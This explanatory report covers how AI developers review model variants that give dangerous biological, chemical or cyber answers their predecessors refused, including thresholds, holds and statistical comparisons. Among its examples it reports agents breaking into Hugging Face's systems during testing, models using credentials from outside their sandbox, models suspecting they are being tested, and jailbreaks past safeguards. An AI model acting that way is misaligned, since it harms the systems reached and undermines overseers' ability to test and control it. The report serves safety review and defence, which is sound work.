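# Release reviews for AI models that show dangerous outputs their predecessors did not

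## What a release review is and what counts as dangerous help

A release review is the assessment in which an AI developer decides whether to release a model, release it with limits, or withhold it. The largest developers have policies that call for a review before they release a major new model. The need for one is less obvious when a developer changes a model that has already passed, by retraining it, compressing it to make it cheaper to run, or connecting it to new tools. When testers repeat the questions they gave the old model, the changed one may give long, detailed answers to questions about biological, chemical or cyber attacks that the old one refused to answer or got wrong.

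That answer may or may not be serious, since many detailed answers are wrong, or are correct but available in any university library. Reviewers have to find out whether this one is serious, and withhold the model from users until they know.

### The vocabulary, with a harmless example

Suppose a company offers a model that helps people with home repairs. The version customers use today is the predecessor. If the company retrains it on newer manuals, the result is a variant. Other variants include a fine-tuned copy (trained further on a narrow set of examples), a distilled copy (a smaller model trained on the larger one's answers), a compressed copy, and the same model with a web browser attached or with different protections.

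Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. If three beginners in ten get a dishwasher running with the manual and a search engine, and six in ten do so when they also have the model, the uplift is three in ten. In a release review, the word refers to an increase in a person's ability to cause severe harm.

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request that it may be able to fulfil. For example, when a customer asks how to rewire a fuse box, the repair model tells them to ring an electrician, although its training data included the wiring diagrams.

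A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer's policy calls for stronger protection. The repair company might decide, before training a model, that once a model can guide a beginner through rewiring a house, only licensed electricians may use that feature. The licence check is then a safeguard, meaning a measure that limits misuse. Other safeguards are the trained refusals and a classifier, a separate program that reads questions and answers and blocks the ones about mains wiring. Residual risk is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place, such as somebody borrowing an electrician's password.

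Real thresholds have the same form but cover much worse harms. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests and releases its models under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help towards creating a known threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar pair of thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*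 (2026), one for people with something like an undergraduate science degree and one for well-funded teams attempting something new.

The threshold for severe harm differs between documents, though. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. So "dangerous help" has no definite meaning until someone specifies who receives the help, what harm it leads towards, and what the person could have done without it.

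### Three things the new answer can mean

The first possibility is that retraining gave the model knowledge or skill that its predecessor lacked. The predecessor would have failed however hard anyone tried to get the dangerous output from it, because it had never learned the material or could not put it together.

It's also possible that the predecessor had the same knowledge and the variant just refuses less often. Training for an unrelated purpose, such as making the model less likely to refuse medical questions, might cause this unintentionally.

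A new model may also act differently as an agent, a system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The old repair model explained how to diagnose a boiler, while the new one connects to the boiler, runs the diagnosis, orders the part and tries again when the first fix fails, possibly with no more knowledge of boilers than before. This matters most in cybersecurity, where OpenAI sets its thresholds largely by what a model can carry out. The High threshold includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and the Critical threshold includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems with no human involved. An agent may also take a harmful step that no user asked for. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against misaligned models (ones whose own conduct departs from what their developers intended).

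One training run can do all of these at once, which makes them hard to distinguish, but the distinction matters because the remedies differ. Developers can perhaps restore lost refusals with more training. New knowledge stays in the model even when it refuses, so an attacker who gets past the refusals has access to it. For an agent, the natural remedy is often to change its tools and permissions, since refusal training does little about a harmful step that the user never requested.

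Testers have a fairly direct way of separating ability from willingness. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, which may mean building a separate copy for the purpose. If the predecessor's copy failed the task and the variant's copy succeeds, the model has become more able. If both succeed, the ability was there all along and only the refusals changed. (A developer that never tested the predecessor in this way has to go back and do it, or it cannot tell the two cases apart.)

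### Available facts and marginal risk

A true statement about a dangerous subject may give no uplift. If the repair model correctly states the voltage of a household socket, nobody gains an ability, because the voltage is printed on household appliances. OpenAI's risk tiers reflect this distinction. A model in the lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or minor uplift to experts. A model in the next tier gives novices meaningful help they would not otherwise have had.

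OpenAI's examples for the lowest tier surprisingly include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, which is roughly what an alarmed tester would describe as a dangerous answer. The level of detail is therefore a poor guide to the tier. Help in the next tier resembles working with a specialist. It is accurate, fitted to the person's situation, hard for a layperson to assemble from open sources, and good enough to get them past their mistakes. A model could give a great deal of uplift without disclosing any secrets, by picking the right facts out of a thousand pages and noticing where the user went wrong.

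The comparison also needs a date. OpenAI measures its High threshold in biology against unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Both baselines exclude today's AI models, which seems sensible because if a baseline kept adding newly released models, each new model would look like a small improvement on the last and none would ever reach the threshold.

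Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other models and tools available today already make possible. Suppose a rival's repair model has been teaching beginners to rewire houses for six months. The company's own variant still gives as much uplift as ever measured against 2021, but its marginal risk may be small, since anyone determined to try dangerous rewiring can already get help from the rival's model. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower after accounting for the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose.

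This argument has some force, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is easily available. But every developer can make the same argument about every other, and the total risk can then rise with nobody accountable for it. The argument also assumes that attackers can use the rival model's dangerous abilities, which strong safeguards may prevent. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even when its own contribution to the total is limited. It seems a review should at least keep absolute and marginal risk separate, however much weight the developer's rules give marginal risk in the release decision.

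### Why the predecessor's approval does not carry over

An approval rests on tests of one set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), with particular tools and safeguards, offered to particular users. If any of these changes, the tests no longer cover what is being offered. But developers do not start the review over for every small update. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures when it fine-tunes, distils or compresses a model that stayed below its High capability threshold, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. OpenAI found its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini below High in every category it tracks, so by default it would have treated a minor variant of either as below High too. A dangerous answer that the predecessor never gave is a good reason to set this default aside and investigate.

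That exemption leaves a gap because it is based only on capability, and a variant can be more dangerous than its predecessor without being more capable. If the predecessor passed because it could not do the harmful task, a loss of refusals changes little. But if it could do the task and passed because it reliably refused, losing those refusals removes the basis for approval, even if every capability score stays the same. OpenAI covers this case elsewhere in the policy by committing to review its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

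The approval was provisional even for the unchanged predecessor. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most a model can do, as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Developers also sometimes foresee that a revised model may be more dangerous. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, cite Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which had crossed an early warning level for cyber attacks. Google released it and disclosed that revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level itself.

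### From company promises to law

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first proposed policies of this kind, and Anthropic adopted one in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the company's original pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Under these if-then commitments, stricter safeguards apply if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind later published its own framework. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many leading developers promised to publish such frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk.

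The frameworks have since changed considerably. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a review of the safety case (a structured, checkable argument that the risk is acceptable) before the external launch of any model that reaches a relevant level. An April 2026 update added lower levels in some fields to detect less extreme risks earlier. Looking back after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) found its preset levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. In the 2026 revision of its framework, it also dropped its commitment to take the full set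 of measures regardless of what competitors do.

Newman and colleagues argued in 2025 that private companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. By 2026 the decision was no longer entirely up to companies, because California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 responds directly to the Californian and European rules.

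Company policies also kept changing. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it is released to the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulators to have the power to block releases, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

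### The steps of a review

Companies divide the work up differently and use different names for the parts. For a variant that gives dangerous answers its predecessor did not, it comes down to this:

1. Hold. Stop the release, and limit who inside the company can run the variant.
2. Confirm. Repeat the test on variant and predecessor under the same conditions, and establish whether knowledge, refusals or agent behaviour changed.
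3. Measure. Estimate the uplift to a realistic attacker, with the model's refusals out of the way, and compare it with the capability thresholds.
4. Review. Give the evidence on capabilities and safeguards to people who did not build the model and can send it back for more testing.
5. Decide. Release the variant, release it with limits, or withhold it, on the basis of the residual risk.
6. Record. Write down the decision, the reasons, and the conditions under which those reasons would cease to hold.
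7. Monitor. Watch how people use the model and what outside testers find, and reopen the review if the evidence changes.

In practice, the steps don't follow a strict order. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before formally finding that it has.

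## Spotting the change and putting the release on hold

A developer usually has to put a model on hold before it has strong evidence that the model is dangerous. OpenAI paused its internal work on Astra on August 7, 2026, because the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber attack. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. If OpenAI had waited for firmer evidence, its staff and automated agents would have kept running the model.

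### Where the first warning comes from

The easiest way for a developer to spot a change is to rerun the same automated tests on each version. Anthropic has tested several models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A return to 20% in the next version would be obvious. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may come from the model recognising the test. Anthropic admits that this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

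Overall scores can also hide a dangerous change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model scored about the same as its predecessor, Opus 5, on the standard safety tests. An alert based on the average score would probably not have gone off. But in multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. When it worked as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

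Rerunning a test repeats any flaws it had the first time. In October 2024, Anthropic found that some of its past evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. Still, if a test brings out only half of what a model can do, a variant may become much more capable before its score changes.

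Expert testers can notice an odd answer and follow it up, which a fixed test can't do. But they are few, and they mostly find problems in subjects they know. Automation has caught up with people on one part of this work, finding jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October 2026 that the company had met its goal of finding them at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for jailbreaks. The comparison covered only the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. A jailbreak shows only that the model will answer, so somebody who knows the science still has to judge whether the answer would help anyone.

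Employees are often the first people to use a new version for real work, so they may see it misbehave as an agent before any tester does. They are less likely to find a biology problem, because few of them have a reason to ask about pathogens. OpenAI uses automated monitoring rather than relying on staff to notice problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes classifiers that flag suspicious activity and automated investigators that then examine the model's tool use and reasoning, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, and it promises to protect them from retaliation. But a strange answer from a model is not a breach of policy, so staff also need an easy way to report one without accusing anybody.

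Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to want a launch to go ahead. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But outside evaluators may not get the version that customers will use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version that differed from the released one.

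Outside evaluators can also be late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review covered the automation of AI research, not weapons or cyber attacks, but a warning that arrives nearly four months later can't inform a launch decision in any field. (Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether it had done so.) Evaluators who work inside the company might shorten the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with some, as part of a plan to give them access like an employee's.

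Users find things that nobody thought to test, because there are so many of them. They can also show how large a change is. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery metrics in the company's scanning. On Anthropic's own test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The two comparisons use different models, so they don't contradict each other, but a test with scores that close to 100% can't show a doubling. However, dangerous users don't report what they find, and by the time other users do, the model has already been released.

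Another developer's accident is also a warning, and a developer that keeps its test logs can search them for similar incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Which changes call for fresh tests

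Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model it has already publicly analysed for risks from chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research. For a model used only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those it has already analysed.

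These rules fit a newly dangerous variant rather badly. They compare it with the strongest model Anthropic has analysed, not with its predecessor, so a mid-sized model could gain a dangerous ability without triggering them if a larger model already had it. They cover only changes in capability, so a loss of refusals doesn't count. The list of risks omits cyber attacks, and the rule for internal models also omits biological weapons. The rules require a published analysis, but not a new test or a hold. In practice Anthropic tests more than the rules require. It ran biological and cyber evaluations on Opus 5.5, although that model's results on chemical and biological risks differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1.

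OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 applies more broadly, to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold when no existing report on safeguards addresses the risk. These include major new models, agents that substantially advance what AI can do (even if only staff use them), and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as new features or permission to fine-tune it. Small updates and distilled models count only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. This is somewhat circular, because a developer can hardly discover such a gain without testing for it. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change the text, so anyone judging a later review should first check which version applied.

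Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which are scores on early-warning tests at which a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing. The margin has to be at least as large as the progress a model could make between rounds, or the alert comes too late. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed one of these thresholds for cyber attack. A variant can only trigger an alert if someone runs the tests on it. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones, giving reviewers a recognised stage between "no concern" and "critical". If a variant reaches a tracked level that its predecessor hadn't reached, reviewers have a documented reason to look harder.

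The older triggers for testing were simple numbers. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute (computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic used a fourfold increase or three months, which it extended to six months in October 2024. These tests mattered because Anthropic's original pledge could require it to pause development, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

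Anthropic lengthened the interval because testing every three months had led its teams to test often instead of well. It had once finished a round three days late, and said that its testers had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. That seems a fair reason, but fixed numbers left less to the company's judgement than the "significantly more capable" standard, which Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets.

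### Changes too small to trigger anything

A fine-tune takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, so it would never set off a trigger based on compute, and it may not set off one based on capability either. A model fine-tuned on customer-service conversations could score as well as before but refuse less often, because it has learned to be accommodating. Compression makes a model smaller, so developers expect it to become slightly worse at everything and may not think to check whether it has become worse at refusing.

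New tools can change what a model can do without changing its weights. With the right tool, a model that could only write code can also run it, read the error message and try again, which is a large change for cyber attacks but a small one for most other uses. OpenAI's wording on new features should cover such a change if someone recognises the tool as significant.

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before each conversation. It can be a safeguard, though few people would think of it as a matter for a safety review. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic wanted to be able to reinforce safety constraints through the model's prompting when it couldn't fix a jailbreak at once. But teams may also edit the prompt to make the model friendlier or its answers shorter, and someone who doesn't know why a sentence is there could remove the protection by deleting it.

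Changes to the other safeguards can alter what users see even more. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Sometimes the new behaviour is deliberate. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, although its safeguards otherwise aim to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's. A tester who didn't know about that decision might well report the result as a dangerous new output. The report would still be worth making, and whoever approved the change could explain it in an hour.

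Small changes also add up. If each of ten updates is slightly worse than the one before, all ten may pass a comparison with their immediate predecessor. The old time limits gave some protection because they forced a full assessment after a few months of accumulated improvements, and Anthropic's regular Risk Reports now partly serve the same purpose. Mowshowitz doubts that going step by step from one model to the next will catch a sudden jump, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its argument.

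It would be sensible to run a short, fixed set of tests after any change to the weights, tools, system prompt or safeguards. The set should include harmful requests, put to the product as customers will use it, to find any that the model used to refuse but now answers. If the weights or tools have changed, the set should also test what the model can do, using a copy that hardly ever refuses. Testers should compare the results with both the most recent version and the last one that went through a full review. No company policy described here requires all of this.

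### The first day

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no procedure for the first day after a worrying result. Parts of the procedure described here are based on what Anthropic and OpenAI have done or planned, and the rest is this report's advice.

1. Fix the exact version. Write down which weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards and settings produced the answer, and store a copy that nobody can alter. Otherwise, testers may spend a week on a version that differs from the one that caused the alarm. (Advice. Anthropic's security plans of 2024 included records of origin for software packages, which is the same idea on a smaller scale.)
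2. Suspend the launch and any wider staff access. This includes scheduled jobs, automated agents and copies already with partners. A few named testers keep their access. (Documented practice. OpenAI paused its Astra workloads until it could move them to an environment with stricter security.)
3. Keep the logs. Switch off automatic deletion and save the failed attempts along with the successful ones, because an answer that appears once in 200 tries is a different finding from one that appears every time. (Partly documented. Anthropic planned central storage of security logs, rules for keeping them and a case file for each incident.)
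4. Restrict who sees the hazardous text. (Documented in principle for sensitive risk reports. The detailed rules below are advice.)
5. Grade the severity. Two grades are enough on the first day. The higher one applies if the answer might bring the variant near a capability threshold, or if anyone outside the test team can already use the variant. Whoever is on duty probably can't tell whether a biology answer is correct, so the grade should depend on the subject and on who has access, and a specialist can lower it later. (Advice.)
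6. Name an owner and a deadline. One person should be able to keep the hold in place without asking the team that wants to launch. The deadline is for the next decision, which is whether to clear the variant or begin a full review. If it passes without an answer, the hold continues. (Advice.)

Deadlines can do harm if people treat them as the date testing must end. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 broke the letter of its policy but, by the company's account, gave it better evidence. For the higher grade, a first decision within two working days seems reasonable, as long as the owner can extend the deadline and has to record why.

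The hazardous text needs separate rules, because a test that works as intended may leave the company holding instructions it wants to keep from attackers. The company should keep the text in one restricted store that records who opens it. Everywhere else, people can refer to it by a case number and a general description, such as "detailed answer on acquiring a restricted material, correctness unknown". Nobody should paste the text into chat, email or a bug tracker, or give it to an AI assistant to summarise. The company should also keep it out of ordinary training data, or the next variant may learn from it. Someone with legal training should look at the case early, since export controls or national security rules may cover some technical material.

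Too much secrecy is also a problem. If only three people can see the evidence, nobody else can tell them they have misread it. Anthropic has faced a similar tradeoff with its Risk Reports. Until July 2026, its policy was to share the unredacted versions with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to spread more widely. Two hundred readers would be far too many for raw answers about weapons, but many people can be told that the variant does something its predecessor didn't without seeing the answers.

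### The case for holding by default, and the cost

A default hold means that a credible report of a dangerous output stops the launch until somebody clears it. The safety reviews that OpenAI requires before employee use and public release come close to this. The main argument for a default hold is that a developer can end it at any time but can't take back an answer that a user has already saved. Another is that it requires the people who want to launch to show that an alarming answer is harmless. Otherwise, the tester who found it has to persuade colleagues who have a launch date, a marketing plan and customers waiting.

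Holding back a variant is often not very disruptive, because customers can keep using the predecessor and only go without the new model's improvements for a few days. Holding back a flagship model is much more disruptive. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The monitoring it added requires about 20% extra computing power, Constantin reports. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases.

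Anthropic warns more broadly that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. This is a serious argument against long, one-sided pauses in development, but a much weaker one against holding one variant for a week, which hardly changes any developer's competitive position.

False alarms seem a bigger worry. If every odd answer stops a launch, staff will hesitate to report them, and testers may come under pressure to leave out the tests most likely to cause a delay. Clearing reports quickly is probably the best protection against this, because a developer that clears most of them within a day or two can put the release on hold for every report without long delays.

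A hold can also keep a worse model in service. If a report about a biology answer had stopped Mythos 5.2, its users would have stayed on Mythos 5.1, which reached outside its sandbox about seven times as often in Anthropic's tests. The owner of the hold therefore has to ask early which model people will use in the meantime. If the predecessor gives the same dangerous answer when testers try harder, holding back the new model protects nobody, and the company has to deal with the model already in use.

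## Checking that the behaviour is new and finding its cause

Once the release is on hold, testers have to find out whether the predecessor would have given the same dangerous answer. Its old test results are a poor guide because tests can change between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the company's policies, graders and test questions change over time. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the company added subjects to one set of tests and replaced a few of the questions when it checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, a small update, carried the same risks as Opus 4. Testers therefore need to run both models again, on the same questions and with the same graders.

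### Setting up a fair comparison

Testers can't compare the models using only the request that raised the alarm, because they singled it out after the new model answered it dangerously. If each model gives dangerous answers to 5% of requests, but to different ones, the predecessor will probably answer that request safely even though it is no safer overall. Testers should therefore compare the models on new requests about the same subject, written before either model has answered any of them.

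The choice of requests can also favour the variant. OpenAI built one test from attacks that its automated attackers had designed to get past its older models. GPT-6 Astra resisted these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but OpenAI acknowledges that the older models were bound to score lower. Using attackers that adapt to whichever model they face avoids most of this problem, and Astra also did better than earlier models against those.

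Both models also need the same tools and the same amount of time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the Institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have become failures, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have appeared to gain an ability that its predecessor already had.

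The two models should also have the same sampling settings, which control how random an answer is, how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. The same setting can still affect each model differently. OpenAI found that the length of a model's reasoning may change during training even when testers request the same effort. It's probably worth running the comparison once with matching settings and once with matching costs.

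Human testers' effort is harder to equalise. A tester may spend two weeks trying to get answers from the variant but only an afternoon on the predecessor. One remedy is to have each tester work on both models in random order and, whenever a technique succeeds on one, try it on the other.

The two versions may normally have different system prompts. Testing each model with its own prompt compares the products that customers will get, while testing both with the same prompt compares the underlying models. If the dangerous answers appear only when each model has its own prompt, the cause is probably in the prompt, and the developer may not need to retrain anything.

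Experts should then grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Someone outside the grading team removes the model names and shuffles the answers, and two specialists independently judge whether each answer is correct and whether it would get a person past a real obstacle. Including some answers already known to be wrong shows how often the graders make mistakes. Blinding is imperfect because an expert may recognise a model by its style. Length can also mislead graders. OpenAI corrects its health test scores for length because long answers can satisfy more items on the grader's checklist without being more useful.

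### Telling knowledge from willingness

The comparison so far shows whether the variant gives more dangerous answers. To learn why, testers repeat it with copies of both models that hardly ever refuse, then compare the results with those from the original models.

| Normal versions | Copies without refusals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Variant gives more dangerous answers | Variant does better | New knowledge or skill, perhaps with weaker refusals too |
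| Variant gives more dangerous answers | Both do equally well | Weaker refusals |
| Variant answers more often, but wrongly | Both fail | More willingness without more ability |
| No difference | Variant does better | New ability that the refusals still hide |

Testers would miss the last case if they looked only at the normal versions. Anthropic found something like it in Claude Opus 4.8, which was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards but performed about the same with them. However, those safeguards may include more than trained refusals.

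A single score can also reflect both a model's knowledge and its willingness to answer harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests with tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests, the rate of harmless responses fell from 98.96% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 98.43% for the later Claude Opus 4. The rate of harmful responses therefore rose by about half, from about 1.0% to 1.6%. Anthropic attributed this partly to Opus 4's greater ability on biological tasks. A more knowledgeable model can do more harm even if it gives no more careless answers. When Anthropic reran the biology requests with its new safeguards in place, the safeguards blocked every harmful response.

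Making a copy that doesn't refuse usually takes extra training, which can damage the model or leave some refusals in place. Testers should use the same procedure on the predecessor and the variant. They can then give both copies difficult but harmless questions from the same field to check that neither has lost ability.

### An invented example with numbers

Suppose testers run each model 200 times. Blind graders flag 2 of the predecessor's answers as accurate and dangerous, and 9 of the variant's. The rates are 1% and 4.5%. (All these numbers are invented.)

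Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives the probability of a gap this large if the two models are really the same. There are 11 flagged answers in 400 runs. With no difference between the models, it's as if someone had shuffled 400 cards, 11 of them marked, and dealt them into two piles of 200. The probability that the predecessor's pile contains exactly k marked cards is

C(200, k) × C(200, 11 − k) ÷ C(400, 11)

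where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cards from n. The probabilities for k = 0, 1 and 2 add up to about 0.031. An equally large gap in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.06.

A comparison of 200 runs per model is a weak test. If the true rates were 1% and 4.5%, it would fail to reach the conventional threshold for significance, p below 0.05, slightly more than half the time. The p-value here is above that threshold, so a manager who wants to launch could report "no significant difference" and ask for the hold to end. But that result depends on which test the developer chose beforehand, which would be a strange basis for deciding whether a release is safe. If the developer had decided to look only for increases, the p-value for the same 11 answers would be 0.03, which counts as significant.

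Testers should run more tests, fixing the size of the new batch in advance and analysing it separately, because anyone who keeps adding runs and rechecking the result will eventually get a low p-value by chance. If each model's underlying rate stays the same, 400 new runs per model would be expected to produce about 4 flagged answers from the predecessor and 18 from the variant, giving a p-value of about 0.004.

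Fisher's test treats the runs as independent, so how the flagged answers are spread across requests also matters. If the testers used 20 requests ten times each, and all nine flagged answers came from one request, they have learned very little about any request but that one.

Even a large p-value wouldn't clear the variant. To clear it, the developer has to show that the rate of dangerous answers is below a limit it set beforehand, which is hard to do with a small test. If the true rate is r, the probability of getting n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound on the rate, which is roughly 3 ÷ n. With no dangerous answers in 200 runs, the bound is about 1.5%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

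Those bounds matter because attackers can repeat a request. At a rate of 1.5%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 78% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to the predecessor in the example. It gave dangerous answers in 1% of runs, so someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The behaviour is therefore not new. It is probably more common in the variant, but customers already have a model that does it.

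Long agent runs cost more than short conversations. GPT-6 Astra's median cost per success in the Institute's network test was $429, so 3,000 similar runs would cost about $1.3 million. The Institute (AISI) has released a tool that stops tests once their results are precise or stable and continues those whose results are still uncertain. This saves money, but for the most expensive tests, reviewers will probably have to decide using a bound well above the one they wanted.

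### Testing many topics at once

A developer rarely tests only one topic. If testers compare the two models on 40 topics and count every p-value below 0.05, they should expect up to two false alarms even if nothing has changed, and the probability of at least one is as high as 87% if the topics are independent. (Fisher's test is cautious with small counts, so the real figures are usually lower.)

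The standard correction divides the significance threshold by the number of topics, which here gives 0.00125. It prevents most false alarms but also makes real changes much harder to detect. In the example above, even the result from the fresh batch of 400 runs wouldn't meet this threshold.

A better approach is to test in two stages. Testers first screen all 40 topics with a lenient threshold such as 0.1, accepting that most of the flagged topics will turn out to be harmless. They then retest only the flagged topics, with new requests and many more runs, and correct for the smaller number of comparisons. They should write down all the topics and thresholds before they start. Otherwise it's hard to tell whether they reported every comparison or only the convenient ones.

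### False alarms

Even a difference too large to be luck may come from the test rather than the model. An automated grader may score confident nonsense as expert help, or score the variant more harshly because somebody updated the grader between runs. The test can also be set up incorrectly. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores nineteen days after publishing the model's system card because it had misconfigured the tests. An expert should regrade the flagged answers from both models and a random sample of the unflagged ones, which may include dangerous answers the grader missed.

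A model's training data may also have included the test material. Early in the training of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI and referred to a fictional company from one of Anthropic's experiments. The training data had included about 150,000 published transcripts from that experiment, without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Anthropic added training based on how Sonnet 3.7, which had not been trained on the transcripts, responded to the same prompts. This removed most of the behaviour, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment for Opus 4. It also began marking its published transcripts so that developers can exclude them from training data.

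A leaked question about weapons is harder to handle. If the variant has memorised the correct answer, its high score is weak evidence that it could solve a new problem, but the model can still give that answer to an attacker. Testers need new questions to measure the skill, and they must also address the risk from the memorised answer.

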